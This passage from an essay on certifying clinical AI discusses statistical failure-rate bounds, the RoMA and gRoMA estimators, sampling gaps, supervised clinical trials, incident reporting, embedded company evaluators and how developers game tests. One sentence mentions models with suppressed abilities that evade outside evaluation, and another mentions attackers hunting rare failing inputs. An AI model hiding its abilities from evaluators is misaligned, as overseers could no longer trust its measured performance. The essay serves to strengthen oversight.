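|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If the true failure rate were above the bound, a run of cases with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Provided each test uses new random cases, a developer cannot lower the bound by training the system to memorise answers. The developer has to reduce failures across the whole range of cases sampled.

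Levy and Perl propose building certification around such bounds. A public authority would first decide what failure rate is acceptable and which inputs the certificate covers. Technical experts would then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate and compare it with the limit. Levy and Perl model this on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. One advantage is that the authority has to state publicly how much risk it accepts, instead of leaving that judgement to the people who run the tests.

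RoMA and gRoMA are meant to estimate how often rare failures happen without observing many of them. RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the AI system's confidence in its strongest wrong answer. It transforms these figures if necessary, fits a bell curve to them, and calculates how often the confidence would cross a danger threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random selection of inputs and averages the results. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1%. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

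gRoMA has several weaknesses as a test for clinical AI. It relies on the bell curve being accurate at the extremes, where failures occur. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this assumption doesn't always hold, for example when language models receive misspelled text. gRoMA also starts only from inputs that the system classified correctly, so a regulator would have to count ordinary mistakes separately. Its error margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any pattern of scores but tends to give a much wider margin than necessary. Even with 30,000 inputs, the margin would be about 0.7 percentage points, too wide to confirm a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A system that gives advice in free text also has no fixed list of wrong answers to measure.

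Counting failures directly avoids these assumptions, but a doctor who spent five minutes checking each of 30,000 conversations would need 2,500 hours. An automated judge would take much less work, but if it wrongly flagged even 0.1% of safe answers, it would report about 30 failures for a perfect system.

Any bound applies only to the kinds of case in the sample. Suppose a system gives dangerous advice in 0.05% of conversations about adults and 2% of those about children. If children make up 1% of the test cases, the overall failure rate is:

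0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.07%

The system would meet a limit of 0.1%. In a clinic where 40% of patients are children, its failure rate would be about 0.83%, twelve times higher. The regulator could prevent this by setting a separate limit for each group of patients, but each limit would need its own large sample.

Test writers also find it hard to sample the questions people really ask. MLCommons warns that its AILuminate prompts are not real user prompts, and that experts wrote them to be clear-cut and easy to assess. A low failure rate on such prompts doesn't establish a low rate on questions from worried patients who leave out important details. Levy and Perl's framework also excludes deliberate attacks. An attacker looks for the rare input that causes a failure, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 offers little protection if the attacker can try 100,000 inputs.

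### Testing in real use

Supervised deployment avoids part of the sampling problem because the patients are real. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested seven AI applications from five organisations. The pilot started with tests of the model, followed by red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail, and then field testing. NIST defines field testing as evaluation during regular use by people in "pseudo-real world conditions". The applications performed modest tasks, such as planning meals and discussing television programmes without revealing the plot.

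Singapore has gone further by examining systems already in use. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a 2025 pilot that paired organisations using generative AI with specialist testing firms.

A supervised trial of clinical AI would be hard to pass with memorised answers or familiarity with exam questions, because patients describe their problems in their own words. It would also be slow. A clinic that saw 40 patients a day would need 75 working days to reach 3,000 patients, enough to support a bound of 0.1% if nothing went wrong, and 750 working days, about three years, to reach 30,000. The developer would probably have replaced the system by then. Several clinics could share the work, but they should not all have similar patients.

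Supervision also makes the results harder to interpret. If a doctor corrects the system's mistakes, patients may do well even though the system's own advice was dangerous. The clinic should record that advice before the doctor changes it. Doctors may trust a system more as they get used to it, and miss errors they would once have caught. If their approval decides whether the system gets a licence, the developer has a reason to train it to sound convincing. Patients' records from several weeks later would be harder to influence. The regulator should choose the clinics, because a developer could improve its results by picking ones with healthier patients.

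### Incident reports and updates

A trial of a few thousand patients will miss rare harms, so a regulator also needs reports after a system is licensed. California's 2025 law on frontier AI relies partly on such reports. In a Carnegie report on the law, Ziosi and others recommend that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. However, reports will not include failures that nobody noticed, and a company that searches carefully for problems will report more of them than a careless one. Punishing developers for the number of reports would give them a reason to stop looking. A regulator would do better to punish concealment more heavily than honest reporting, and to compare systems by incidents per patient treated.

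A developer could also pass with a cautious version of a model and later update it in ways that make the result invalid. Full recertification after every update would be slow and might discourage developers from fixing faults quickly. A regulator could instead require an automated test with fresh secret questions after small updates, and another supervised trial after a change of base model or a new use. The regulator could also have the enclave record a fingerprint of the model's weights, then check later whether a hospital was using the version that passed.

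### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a system from the outside cannot show how many failed versions the developer discarded, or whether the developer created training data to imitate the exam. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* notes that independent auditors typically have access only to the public version of a system. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* argues that some problems, such as suppressed abilities, are hard to detect without examining a model's internal calculations. It proposes an enclave that would let evaluators measure those calculations without copying the model.

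Another solution is for evaluators to work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, would have access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot block their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

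OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI systems behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings. Each of the four organizations works in an agreed area and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

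People with this kind of access could ask how many versions the company had tried, compare the training tasks with the exam, and read internal discussions about why a score had risen. This would make it harder for a company to hide repeated attempts or deliberate training on leaked questions.

The arrangements are still far from a licensing inspection. The evaluators lack the legal powers of bank examiners, and the companies chose them and agreed the terms with them. A delay could matter a lot if it lasted until after a model's release, and even a narrow redaction could remove the detail that readers most need. Evaluators may also hesitate to criticise a company that could end their access. A certification law could address these problems by having the regulator appoint the evaluators, guaranteeing their access, and requiring companies to give the regulator an unredacted report, even if the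 public version leaves out trade secrets.

### Does every test become a target?

A sceptic could argue that all these designs only postpone the problem, citing Campbell's law, the principle that high stakes corrupt a measure. Secret questions leak, developers learn to expect audits, and even patients' outcomes can improve just because a system gets easier patients.

Some tests are much harder to game than others. Suppose a developer that cares only about its score has a million dollars to spend. Spending it on memorising old questions would add 10 points on a fixed test, while spending it on better medical training would add 2.5 points on any version of the test, so the developer would choose memorisation. If the regulator replaced 80% of the questions, memorisation would add only about 2 points, and the developer would choose medical training instead.

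Such a developer still has no reason to improve skills outside the test, and it may later find a new shortcut. The regulator could watch for both problems by checking how much of each gain in certification scores also appears in audits and patients' records. If that share fell, the test would need changing.
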